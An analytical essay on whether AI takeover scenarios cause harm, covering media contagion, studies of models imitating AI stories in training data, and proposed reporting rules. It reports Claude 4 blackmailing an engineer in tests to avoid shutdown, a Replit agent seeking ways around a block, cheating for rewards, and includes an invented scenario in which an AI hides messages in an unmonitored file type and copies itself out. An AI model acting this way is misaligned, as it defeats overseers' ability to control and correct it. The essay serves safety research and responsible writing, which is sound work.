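If there were 20 such attacks a year, detecting a 13% increase would take about 50 years of data before publication and another 50 after. Detecting a doubling would take little more than a year of data on each side. Counting attacks could therefore reveal a large effect but would almost certainly miss a modest one. The formula is also only a rough guide when the counts are small. It assumes that attacks are independent, so copycat attacks would mean that more years of data are needed than these estimates suggest.

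Even a clear doubling of attacks would be hard to interpret, because other things have changed since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Companies have built more data centers, AI systems have become more capable, and more people have begun to worry about their jobs. Any of these could increase attacks on the industry. A useful count would at least have to separate attacks by motive, leaving still fewer cases for each comparison.

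Threats are more common than attacks, but they are an imperfect substitute because the number recorded depends on how carefully companies and police look for them. Both probably look harder after a well-publicized attack, so a rise in recorded threats after April 2026 could partly reflect closer monitoring.

Persuasion is easier to study than violence, because researchers can randomly assign people to read different texts. One group could read a takeover scenario and another an equally gripping story about something else, and both could then answer questions about hopelessness, lawful protest and whether violence is ever justified. If 5% of the comparison group approved of violence, detecting a rise to 6% would take a little over 8,000 readers in each group, which is large but feasible for a survey. Researchers could also compare the two endings of *AI 2027* to see whether the effect differs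 when people avert the disaster.

Such an experiment would need safeguards for anyone it distressed, and it would measure attitudes rather than attacks. If a scenario did not change even what thousands of people said about violence, the claim that it persuades people to commit violence would look much weaker, though the scenario could still harm some susceptible readers.

### People who build destructive agents

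A human reader can indirectly copy the AI in a takeover story by telling a real AI system to behave like it. In April 2023 an anonymous user created ChaosGPT from Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model pursue a goal over many steps. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity and global dominance. It searched the web for information about weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, with no known harm beyond that. The goals resemble those of AI villains in decades of films, but this does not show that any particular story inspired the project, and the user may have meant it as a joke, a warning or a way to get attention. AI agents are far more capable now, so someone who repeated the experiment could do more damage. Surette's point about instructions also matters more here than for attacks on buildings, because a scenario that explained in working detail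 how an AI escaped its overseers could help someone build an AI that did the same.

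## Whether AI models imitate the stories they are trained on

ChaosGPT pursued destructive goals because a user typed them in. Another worry is that a model might imitate the AIs in takeover stories it was trained on, even if no one asks it to. Several teams tested this in 2026 by training otherwise identical models on different text.

### How text could shape behaviour

During pretraining, a model can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) more easily if it works out who is speaking, because a person's values and style stay fairly constant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis that follows from this, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of the many speakers a model has learned to simulate. If this is right, the assistant may inherit values that its developers never chose.

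Post-training covers only some situations. For example, it might teach a model to be honest and polite in conversation but never put the model in charge of a company's email. If the model later finds an email saying that engineers plan to shut it down, it may do what its pretraining text makes likely. That text includes fiction, in which an AI that discovers such a plan often tries to stop it.

A model can learn a behaviour from training text that describes it without showing examples. Transformer gives the example of a model that researchers fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German.

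Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It had published transcripts of experiments involving a deceptive AI, and an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on that AI's persona during training. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. The model also mentioned Jones Foods, a company invented for the experiments, which links its behaviour to a particular text, much as a reference to Agent-4 would in an attacker's notes. This is good evidence of a copycat act, but finding out whether such text makes misconduct more common requires comparing models.

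### Pretraining on good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For other models, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries about AI systems that behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

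The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown. Another AI model had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question, based on Agent-4's plans for its successor, is whether to make the next model loyal to its developers or to the AI designing it. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

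The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. For the last two columns, the prompt also told them that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| Training text | Before post-training: covered questions | Before: held-back questions | After post-training: covered questions | After: held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
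| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training narrowed the gap between this model and the one trained without those documents from 36 percentage points to 25.

The results for negative text are less consistent. When it was spread throughout training, it raised misaligned answers by only six points on the covered questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when they added a much smaller amount of negative text at the end of pretraining, misaligned answers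 rose sharply on both sets of questions, and some of the increase remained after post-training.

A takeover scenario on the web would usually be mixed in with the rest of the training data, so the fourth row is a better guide to its likely effect than the fifth. However, developers often save text they consider high quality for a final stage called midtraining, and a well-written scenario could end up there.

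The filtered model supports the worry more directly, because it shows what happens when negative stories are missing. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing takeover stories. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so the six-point rise could partly reflect chance differences between training runs, although the fall to 9% is probably too large to explain that way. The models were also far too small to carry out most of the plans in the questions, so the test measured which action they chose, not what they would do with real tools.

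### Good stories in Claude's training

Anthropic studied the question because Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situations that led to it. They concluded that the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model use tools and act on its own.

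In one test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. One would expect this if safety training had associated good conduct with the character called Claude, and the model relied on other ideas about AI when the name changed. The test doesn't show where those ideas came from.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that acted in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Although the stories were not about blackmail or the other misconduct in the tests, training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

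Some of the stories described characters' thoughts as they set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychological content mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, public-domain novels rewritten to include a helpful AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, reduced misaligned answers far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices did. Much of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a question about oversight. Anthropic had better results with fiction, perhaps partly because it used more capable models and its stories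 explained the reasons behind good decisions.

### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the blackmail came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This may be right, but *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't test it, because training on stories that portray AI as good could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. To test the claim, Anthropic would have to pretrain a Claude model without that text and see whether it blackmailed people less often.

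Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct without using stories about AI. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct from 22% to about 1%, but 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced it only to 15%. The advice explained why some actions were better than others, while most of the examples did not. The original problem may therefore have had more to do with missing ethical reasoning than with too many fictional villains.

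A model can also learn self-preservation from stories about people. Researchers estimated which training texts had contributed most to one model's statement that it preferred to keep functioning. A script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that resists being switched off in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, ranked first. But as Bronson Schoen pointed out in a comment on Turner's essay about the problem, a passage about an exhausted man facing a snake in the wilderness ranked second. Without the HAL script, the training data would still have contained the idea that living things try to stay alive.

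*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides experimental evidence that human characters in training stories can influence a model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of these, a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after someone insulted them. A filter for stories about evil robots would have missed all 100, because the advisers were human. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with insults.

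### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closest to replicating Tice and colleagues' work. In March 2026 the company took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from Tice and colleagues. A third copy was trained on neither. The company then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but omitted the safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

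On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. On most of the seven tests of ordinary conversation, the copy that had read about bad AI did about as well as the one that had read about good AI, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the copies acted as agents, such as by writing code for impossible tasks, all three had similar average scores.

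The copy trained on bad examples even did better than the one trained on good examples in a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests either kind of document may draw attention to the subject and make good behaviour easier to learn later. That explanation would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that bad text spread throughout pretraining led to better behaviour after post-training. The finding is hard to reconcile with simple imitation, since a model that copied whatever it read should have behaved worse.

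Anthropic's results lasted better. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. But their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Many of Anthropic's documents also discussed Claude by name, while Tice and colleagues' documents were about AI systems in general. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's effect lasted and the other mostly faded.

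Other studies suggest that training documents matter most when later training does not fully determine how a model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how easily later training can override such an effect. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who followed a charter of rules even when it cost them money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in a test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that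 favoured profit, it did so only 13% of the time.

In conversation, the profit-seeking model still endorsed the charter about as often as the other model did. A model's answers about its values may therefore reflect what it has read without predicting what it will do. A little post-training might undo the influence of a takeover story, but a few badly chosen examples might also undo the influence of thousands of good ones.

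It is unclear when in training good text works best. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it late. Minder and colleagues inserted short moral reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. Starting early led to safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, but adding the reflections only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about four percentage points to 19 with a larger model and more training text. This advantage depended on post-training that matched the character in the reflections. The two teams used different documents and tests, so their findings don't directly contradict.

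### One more story

The AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". Tice and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. They spread 5.5 billion tokens of negative text throughout training, and misaligned answers to the covered questions rose by six points. That much text would equal 110,000 takeover scenarios of 50,000 tokens each, so if each contributed equally, one would add about 0.00005 points. If a popular scenario prompted 1,000 articles and discussions of the same length, their combined effect would be about 0.05 points, before any post-training.

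The effect may not be so evenly spread. The 500 million tokens added at the end of pretraining would equal only 10,000 scenarios, but they raised the rate of misaligned answers by 29 points. A story could also matter more if it closely resembled the situation a model was in. Still, its effect would have to be thousands of times larger than this estimate for an author to notice it in a test.

The AI Futures Project's argument that post-training matters more than pretraining is less well supported. The group pointed to Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be and not like the Terminator. Kutasov and colleagues later concluded that Claude 4 had fallen back on pretraining in the situations its safety training had not covered. A reader of the group's reply had already raised the same objection. If takeover stories affect models at all, they probably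 do so most in unusual situations, such as when a model has great power.

The group also cites a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic, in which a model cheated more after it was trained on documents saying that Claude often cheated to earn rewards. Post-training sharply reduced the cheating, though a slight increase remained in one condition. The group expects training on difficult tasks to be a greater danger than stories. It mentions an AI coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file against instructions and looked for ways around the block when the company cut off its access. Training that rewards success regardless of the method could produce such behaviour even if the training data contained no stories about rebellious machines.

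In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), published under the pseudonym TurnTrout, Turner argues that training a model to predict texts about powerful AI with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals, and may also help it get around security measures. According to Transformer, Turner finds it suspicious that misbehaviour in real models so closely matches what people had predicted online. The writers may simply have been right, researchers may be finding only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour.

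Turner and the AI Futures Project disagree less about what to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked Turner to say clearly that people should remain free to discuss how AI might go wrong. Turner at first thought this too defensive, but later added the heading "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He also wrote that self-censorship would change too little of the training data to matter among trillions of tokens. He did not rule out that public discussion does some harm, which would depend on how strong the effect is and whether developers do anything about it.

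### What developers can filter

Developers can leave takeover stories out of the training data, which the AI Futures Project considers a far better solution than asking everyone to stop writing them. However, filters miss some of these stories, and Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text. Developers can instead label stories as good or bad during pretraining, so that the model learns to tell them apart and can recognize unlabelled bad ones.

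Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. One commenter on Turner's essay wanted to use AI systems to help align more powerful ones, and doubted that they could do this without knowing how alignment fails. Turner replied that the aim was to avoid strengthening models' tendency to deceive, not to keep them ignorant of deception. There is a clearer case for filtering out details of how researchers monitor and test models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a model without this information would have to work out how to evade security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed the attempt.

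In Tice and colleagues' experiments, filtering added little once the training text included good documents. After post-training, models trained with good documents gave misaligned answers to 9% of the covered questions without filtering and 7% with it. For a developer with limited time, writing good documents therefore seems more useful than trying to remove every bad one.

### Comparing models with human readers

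The amount of exposure seems to matter for models, as it does for people, but timing may matter more. In *Story Imprinting*, a larger share of stories about sabotage in training led to more sabotage. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, though, a small amount of negative text at the end of pretraining had a larger effect than ten times as much spread throughout.

The evidence for identification is, if anything, clearer for models than for people. In *Story Imprinting*, models picked up habits more often from characters who resembled them. A helpful assistant copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and a prompt that made the assistant unhelpful reversed this preference. This suggests that a fictional AI that is polite and competent but gradually turns on its developers could influence models more than an obvious monster would. But the researchers used fine-tuning, which has a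 much more concentrated effect than a story in the pretraining data.

Good stories also have a protective effect that resembles the Papageno effect in people. Many of Tice and colleagues' good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they show both the temptation and how to resist it. The model trained on filtered text, which contained few such examples, did much worse than the model trained with good ones. In models, the protective effect is better established than the harmful effect, since good text helped in several experiments and bad text sometimes did no harm.

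Media contagion among people depends on a small minority of susceptible readers. Every copy of a model was trained on the same text, so it makes more sense to look for susceptible situations, such as a task that post-training never covered or a prompt that gives the AI a different name. If a story affects behaviour in one of these situations, it could affect every copy that encounters that situation. But unlike a newspaper editor dealing with the public, a developer can choose what the model is trained on and test it before release.

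## Reporting rules that could be adapted for AI scenarios

Developers can keep a takeover scenario out of their training data, but its author and the journalists who cover it still have to decide what human readers should see. No organization appears to have drawn on media contagion research to publish rules for takeover scenarios. In *How not to write the cookbook of doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher asked for earlier work on describing AI takeover without giving people ideas, but nobody who replied could name any.

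Existing advice covers parts of the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends avoiding hyperbole and mentioning lawful actions, such as writing to elected representatives, because warnings that offer no source of hope leave people feeling hopeless. *Meta alignment communication guide*, by an individual writer, begins with advice on jargon. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* applies to the campaign group's own events, online platforms and forums.

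This advice is mostly about persuading people or treating them well, and it can conflict with suicide guidelines. For example, the Center for AI Safety suggests mentioning real incidents, including one in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager towards suicide. A passing mention has room for only one cause, and suicide guidelines advise against presenting a suicide that way. Anyone affected by this subject can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line.

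### The rules one by one

The same rule can mean different things for scenario authors, journalists who cover scenarios, and journalists who cover attacks on AI companies. The table gives separate versions of a rule where its meaning differs.

| Original rule | Mechanism it addresses | Does it plausibly operate here? | Adapted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | People learn how to carry out the act | Yes for reports of attacks. For scenarios, only if working detail could help someone build a destructive agent or help a model evade its monitors | **Attacks:** leave out how the attacker made the weapon or reached the target. **Scenarios:** give the type of step without working instructions |
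| Do not name the perpetrator | Fame rewards attackers and gives admirers a role model | Yes for human attackers. A fictional AI cannot want fame, but a real model might identify with a character that has its name | **Attacks:** use the attacker's name as little as possible. **Scenarios:** invent names for AI systems and their developers |
| Avoid prominence and repetition | The story reaches more susceptible readers, more often | Yes for attacks. Possibly for scenarios, but authors write them to reach many people | **Attacks:** do not repeat the story without new facts. **News about scenarios:** do not retell the extinction scene in every article about AI. **Authors:** no rule |
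| Avoid sensational headlines | Drama attracts attention and can glamorize the act | Yes for attacks. A frightening headline about a scenario could add to despair, but nobody has tested this | Keep "could" in the headline and say whose forecast it is |
| Do not blame a single cause | Readers with the same problem identify with the person | Yes for attackers' motives. In a scenario, a single culprit could become a target | **Attacks:** do not blame one text or movement. **Scenarios:** show the pressures and decisions that led to the disaster |
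| Do not present the act as inevitable or as a solution | The act seems to be the only way out | Plausibly. Certainty of disaster could lead to despair or seem to justify violence | Show where people could change the outcome, and state how likely the author thinks it is |
| Say where to find help | Readers see an alternative to the act | Plausibly, but untested for AI | Add lawful ways to respond, and a crisis line if the text deals with despair |

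I would exempt authors from the rule on prominence because following it would defeat the purpose of writing. Even for suicide, where the evidence on heavy coverage is much better, guidelines have not clearly changed where editors place stories.

Following the last rule takes more than listing contact details. Protective stories about suicide show someone like the reader getting through a crisis, so a scenario might show a nurse or a teacher giving evidence at a public hearing. The hearing has to make a believable difference to the plot, or readers will conclude that lawful action is useless. Journalists who don't want to campaign for a particular policy can say when a consultation closes and how to respond.

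### Reporting attacks on AI companies

Existing rules apply almost unchanged to attacks on AI companies, because the perpetrator is a person whom others can copy. Samaritans advises against presenting suicide as an understandable response to a crisis. An article that called firebombing an understandable response to the risk of extinction would make a similar mistake. The charity also warns against calling several deaths a "spate" when they may be unrelated. Calling the Indianapolis shooting and the San Francisco firebombing "a wave of anti-AI terror" would have been misleading for the same reason.

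Even writers who ask for restraint can overlook these rules. The Tech Policy Press essay against apocalyptic rhetoric includes details that its argument doesn't need. It names the man accused of the San Francisco attack, describes his document, and quotes the opening of an earlier bomber's manifesto, while calling that bomber an inspiration to many anti-technology extremists.

The essay also reports that journalists making a podcast about AI had interviewed the suspect before the attack, and that he told them AI would probably end the human race. WHO advises caution when interviewing people who have been suicidal. A reporter who meets someone terrified of AI could take similar care, for example by asking how they are coping. The belief alone is weak evidence of danger, since many people who hold it would never hurt anyone.

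The rule about single causes is especially useful when people argue over who is to blame. *You can't trust violence*, by an advocate of reducing AI risk, calls it a double standard to blame those who warn about AI for other people's violence. A commentator quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also doesn't blame them, but says that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification for extreme action. A news report can describe what an attacker believed without taking a side in this dispute. It can also include the practical argument in *You can't trust violence* that terrorism would discredit the cause it was meant to help. That gives frightened readers a reason to reject violence even if they think the danger is real.

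### Reporting on scenarios

Journalists can easily make a scenario sound more certain than its author does. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) discusses a former Anthropic researcher's warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If a journalist drops "could", the warning becomes a prediction with a date. Such a prediction combines the claims that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that everyone will die.

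Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying a guess for each step of a scenario can give a misleading estimate of the overall risk, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose there are three steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If one underlying fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, determines all three, the chance is 50%. A reporter does better to ask the scenario's author for an estimate of the whole outcome, the assumptions behind it and what evidence would change it.

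Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) follows some of this advice. The headline includes "could" and "if the worst fears come true", and the article says that no scientific method can determine the odds. The headline is still frightening, though, and many people will read nothing else. An article about *AI 2027* should mention both endings, because readers who hear only about the "race" ending will think the authors predict extinction.

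Some critics want journalists to stop describing AI in human terms. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) compares an AI system that broke into another company with a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. It cites Associated Press guidance that reporters should "explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it". Davis (2026) argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that humanizing language can exaggerate the threat.

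This advice is good for news about real incidents, where readers learn more from an account of what the system did and which safeguards the company had left out than from "the AI went rogue." It is harder to apply to takeover scenarios, because their central claim is that an AI could pursue ends its developers did not intend, and reporters need to be able to describe that claim. They could write "The researchers think training could produce a system that resists shutdown," which describes it without suggesting that the machine has feelings.

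### Names when the perpetrator is an AI

A fictional AI's name matters because real models might learn from it. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about documents on a specific model than about documents on AI in general, because a later model might identify with the one described. It adds that this may partly explain why the chatbot Grok's unwanted personalities have been hard to remove. The idea also fits Anthropic's finding that Claude behaved worse in one test under a different name.

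The evidence for leaving out a real model's name is thin, but an author loses little by writing about an invented one, as *AI 2027* does with Agent-4. If a real model breaks into a company's systems, however, customers and regulators need to know which model it was and who made it, so leaving its name out of news reports would mainly protect the developer.

Authors can invent company staff too. A story in which a real executive dooms humanity makes that person an easy target, and the executive cannot answer an accusation about something that has not happened. Journalists reporting on real decisions need to name executives, but they don't need to publish their home addresses or daily routines. They seldom need to name junior employees.

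The reasons for publishing a human attacker's name are the same as after a mass shooting, and later articles can usually omit it.

### How much detail a scenario needs

The main objection to adapting the rule about methods is that a scenario's argument may depend on its details. Readers of a suicide report lose little if it leaves out the method, because they already know that suicide is possible, whereas many readers of a takeover scenario doubt that a takeover is possible. If the author writes only that the AI "escaped", a sceptic can fairly say that the author has assumed the point in dispute. Experts also need detail to find mistakes, such as a plan that requires more computing power than anyone has.

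However, most of the argument depends on the conditions for each step, which an author can describe without giving instructions. To judge whether an AI could copy itself out of a company, a reader needs to know what access it had, why nobody noticed and how long it took, but not the commands it used. Similarly, if the AI persuades an employee to approve a transfer, the author can say so without composing the message.

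When a claim depends on technical detail, the author could give that detail privately to developers and government testers, and publish only their verdict on whether the step would work. The one formal answer to the question in *How not to write the cookbook of doom* is similarly to limit the audience to vetted people. The public would then have to trust reviewers it can't check, some of whom may work for the companies the scenario criticizes. Including at least one reviewer with no ties to the industry would help.

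The researcher who asked the question also considered who might misuse such detail. Anyone who did would have to be malicious, read this kind of material and not already have the ideas in it, and few people meet all three conditions. A commenter added that most published examples involve abilities far beyond those of AI at the time, such as building self-replicating machines. The researcher replied by pointing to ChaosGPT, whose creator had tried to build a destructive agent as soon as the tools existed.

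Others argue that leaving out detail is pointless because an AI capable of taking over would not need a published plan. I find this convincing for general strategy. A system that could outwit governments could also work out that it should hide its intentions, so an author who writes this gives nothing away. The argument is weaker for facts that a system can't work out by reasoning, such as which activity logs a particular company checks. It is also weaker for less capable systems and for people who want to misuse them.

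The rule should therefore cover only working instructions for an attack and non-public details of how developers monitor and test their models. Scenarios can still discuss strategy, motives and politics. *AI 2027* would probably need few cuts, if any.

### A passage before and after revision

Here is an invented passage from a takeover scenario. Suppose Corvus is a real AI model and Dana Reyes is a real executive. The technical detail is deliberately vague, but a real draft might name the monitoring program and the type of file.

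> By March 2029 it was already too late. Corvus had noticed that the program watching it never opened one type of file, so it hid its messages there and copied itself to a server overseas. Dana Reyes, the chief executive whose greed had caused all this, slept through the night that doomed mankind. Nobody could have stopped what followed. By December every city on Earth was silent.

A revised version might read:

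> This is a fictional forecast. Its author thinks there is about a one in ten chance of a similar disaster by 2035. In March 2029 an AI system called Kestrel evades its monitors and copies itself to computers outside the company that built it. An engineer had reported the weakness in January. Fixing it would have taken six weeks, but a competitor was about to release its own system, no law required the fix, and the board voted to go ahead without it. Regulators learn about the copy within days. They could still order data centers to shut it down, but they have never practised this and spend three weeks arguing about who is in charge, and by December nearly everyone is dead.

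The most damaging change is leaving out the monitoring program's blind spot, because a reader who doubts that an AI could evade its monitors no longer sees how it might. The engineer's report and the six-week delay partly make up for this by letting readers judge whether a company would release a system with a known weakness. Most readers can judge that better than a claim about file types.

Replacing Corvus with Kestrel makes the danger feel more remote, especially to people who use Corvus every day. Replacing Reyes with a board, a competitor and a gap in the law removes the story's villain and slows it somewhat, but it shows readers why a different chief executive might have done the same. An author with evidence of a real executive's recklessness should publish it as journalism, where the executive can respond.

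The revision replaces "Nobody could have stopped what followed" with two missed opportunities. This makes the passage less bleak, but it would be dishonest if the author believed that no one could have prevented the disaster. That author should keep the original claim and say how confident they are in it. The rule is meant to prevent false certainty, and applying it shouldn't create false hope.

The revision cuts only the image of the silent cities. It still says that nearly everyone dies, because leaving this out would hide what the author is warning about. The opening label delays the story, and many authors would rather put it in a note, but people often copy a passage without its notes. A note at the end could tell readers about a real consultation on emergency powers over data centers, and would take them a few seconds to read.

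### Marking text for exclusion from training

A newspaper can't hide an article from only its most susceptible readers, but writers can at least try to keep an AI scenario from AI models while leaving it available to people.

One way is to include a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that lets developers find documents containing it and drop them from their training data. Researchers introduced these strings in 2022 with BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, so that models could not do well by memorizing the answers. The string also serves as a check, because a model that can reproduce it must have seen it in training. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes after an early version of Claude 4 absorbed details from a fictional experiment.

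Developers only partly honour these marks. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it drops documents containing either of two well-known canaries, and sometimes whole collections of related documents. But *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro could both reproduce a canary, so at least some text containing it got past Anthropic's filter, though this doesn't show how much.

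Google chooses to filter for the test questions themselves rather than for canaries. In the discussion below the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this because it also catches unmarked copies. That is a good reason when the aim is to protect tests, but a takeover scenario contains no test questions, so this method would let it through even if its author had marked it with a canary.

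A mark also doesn't cover text that other people write. Anthropic found that reworded questions from a mathematics competition, along with solutions and model-generated answers, had stayed in its training data despite several kinds of filtering. If a scenario prompts 1,000 unmarked articles of the same length, marking the original lets developers filter out only about a thousandth of the text.

Website owners can also use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages not to collect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company's crawler follows standard practice on these files and does not access pages that require a login or a CAPTCHA. Other companies' crawlers may be less careful. When *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* appeared, the robots.txt files of several major sites for AI safety writing did not exclude AI crawlers. A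 robots.txt file also doesn't protect text that people copy to other sites, a problem that *Keeping content out of AI training datasets* describes for tests stored in public code repositories.

Researchers who publish datasets can also use a free tool that puts a dataset behind a download page with basic protection against crawlers and adds a canary. Setup takes less than 30 minutes. TurnTrout, who offered a bounty for the tool, warns that it will not stop the most sophisticated crawlers. It also suits datasets better than stories meant for the public.

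It isn't clear that authors should mark whole scenarios. Tice and colleagues found that text about misaligned AI made models worse in some conditions but not others, and marking a whole scenario would also exclude passages in which people or AI systems behave well. The case is stronger for marking a technical appendix on monitoring and testing, which could help a model evade its overseers. An author could put the appendix on a separate page and mark only that page.

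Labelling fiction as fiction may also help. Anthropic believes the Claude 4 models were confused because they were trained on many transcripts that did not mention the study they came from. It reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 still sometimes mentioned instructions from Jones Foods, the company invented for the experiment, but never followed them. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to connect the scenario with the study. Other changes in training could explain its better behaviour, but a label takes little effort to add and also helps human readers.

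### Drafting and testing a rule

Suicide reporting guidelines seem to work best when journalists help write them. Scotti Requena and colleagues describe a one-day workshop in Guyana with editors from all the major media companies, and workshops in each of Slovenia's nine health regions. A workshop on takeover scenarios would need scenario authors, who know which details the argument needs, and security researchers, who know which details could be misused. Journalists and contagion researchers should also take part.

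The group could start with one rule, such as naming the type of step but leaving out working instructions. Each participant would separately mark the sentences in a few existing scenarios that they would cut. The group would then rewrite the rule or add an exception where participants disagreed. Authors won't be able to follow the rule if outsiders can't agree on what breaks it, so two people who had not attended would apply the new wording to other texts. The group would calculate Cohen's kappa to see whether the two agreed more often than they would by chance.

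The next step is to test whether writers follow the rule. Researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a group of newsrooms now and the rest six months later, instead of making the usual before-and-after comparison. If 45% of articles already followed the rule, detecting a rise to 60% would take about 170 articles in each group, or more if articles from the same newsroom tend to be alike. There are probably too few new AI scenarios for such a trial, but researchers could ask scenario authors to revise the same passage and give the rule to a randomly chosen half of them.

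Researchers would then have to test whether the rule helps readers. They could randomly assign each reader to one version of a scenario and measure hopelessness, approval of violence and willingness to take lawful action. Four rules, each either applied or not, would produce 16 versions, and half of all readers would see any given rule applied. About 16,000 readers would be enough to detect a rise in approval of violence from 5% to 6% for one rule. Researchers could use the same readers to test all four rules at once, provided that the rules don't strongly affect one another.

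The same experiment should measure whether each change makes the scenario harder to understand or less plausible. Readers could explain in their own words how the disaster happened and say how plausible they found it. Researchers should decide in advance how much loss of understanding they would accept, for example a fall of five percentage points in the share of readers who can explain the main steps. If a revised version leaves people just as hopeless and less able to follow the argument, authors should keep the original.
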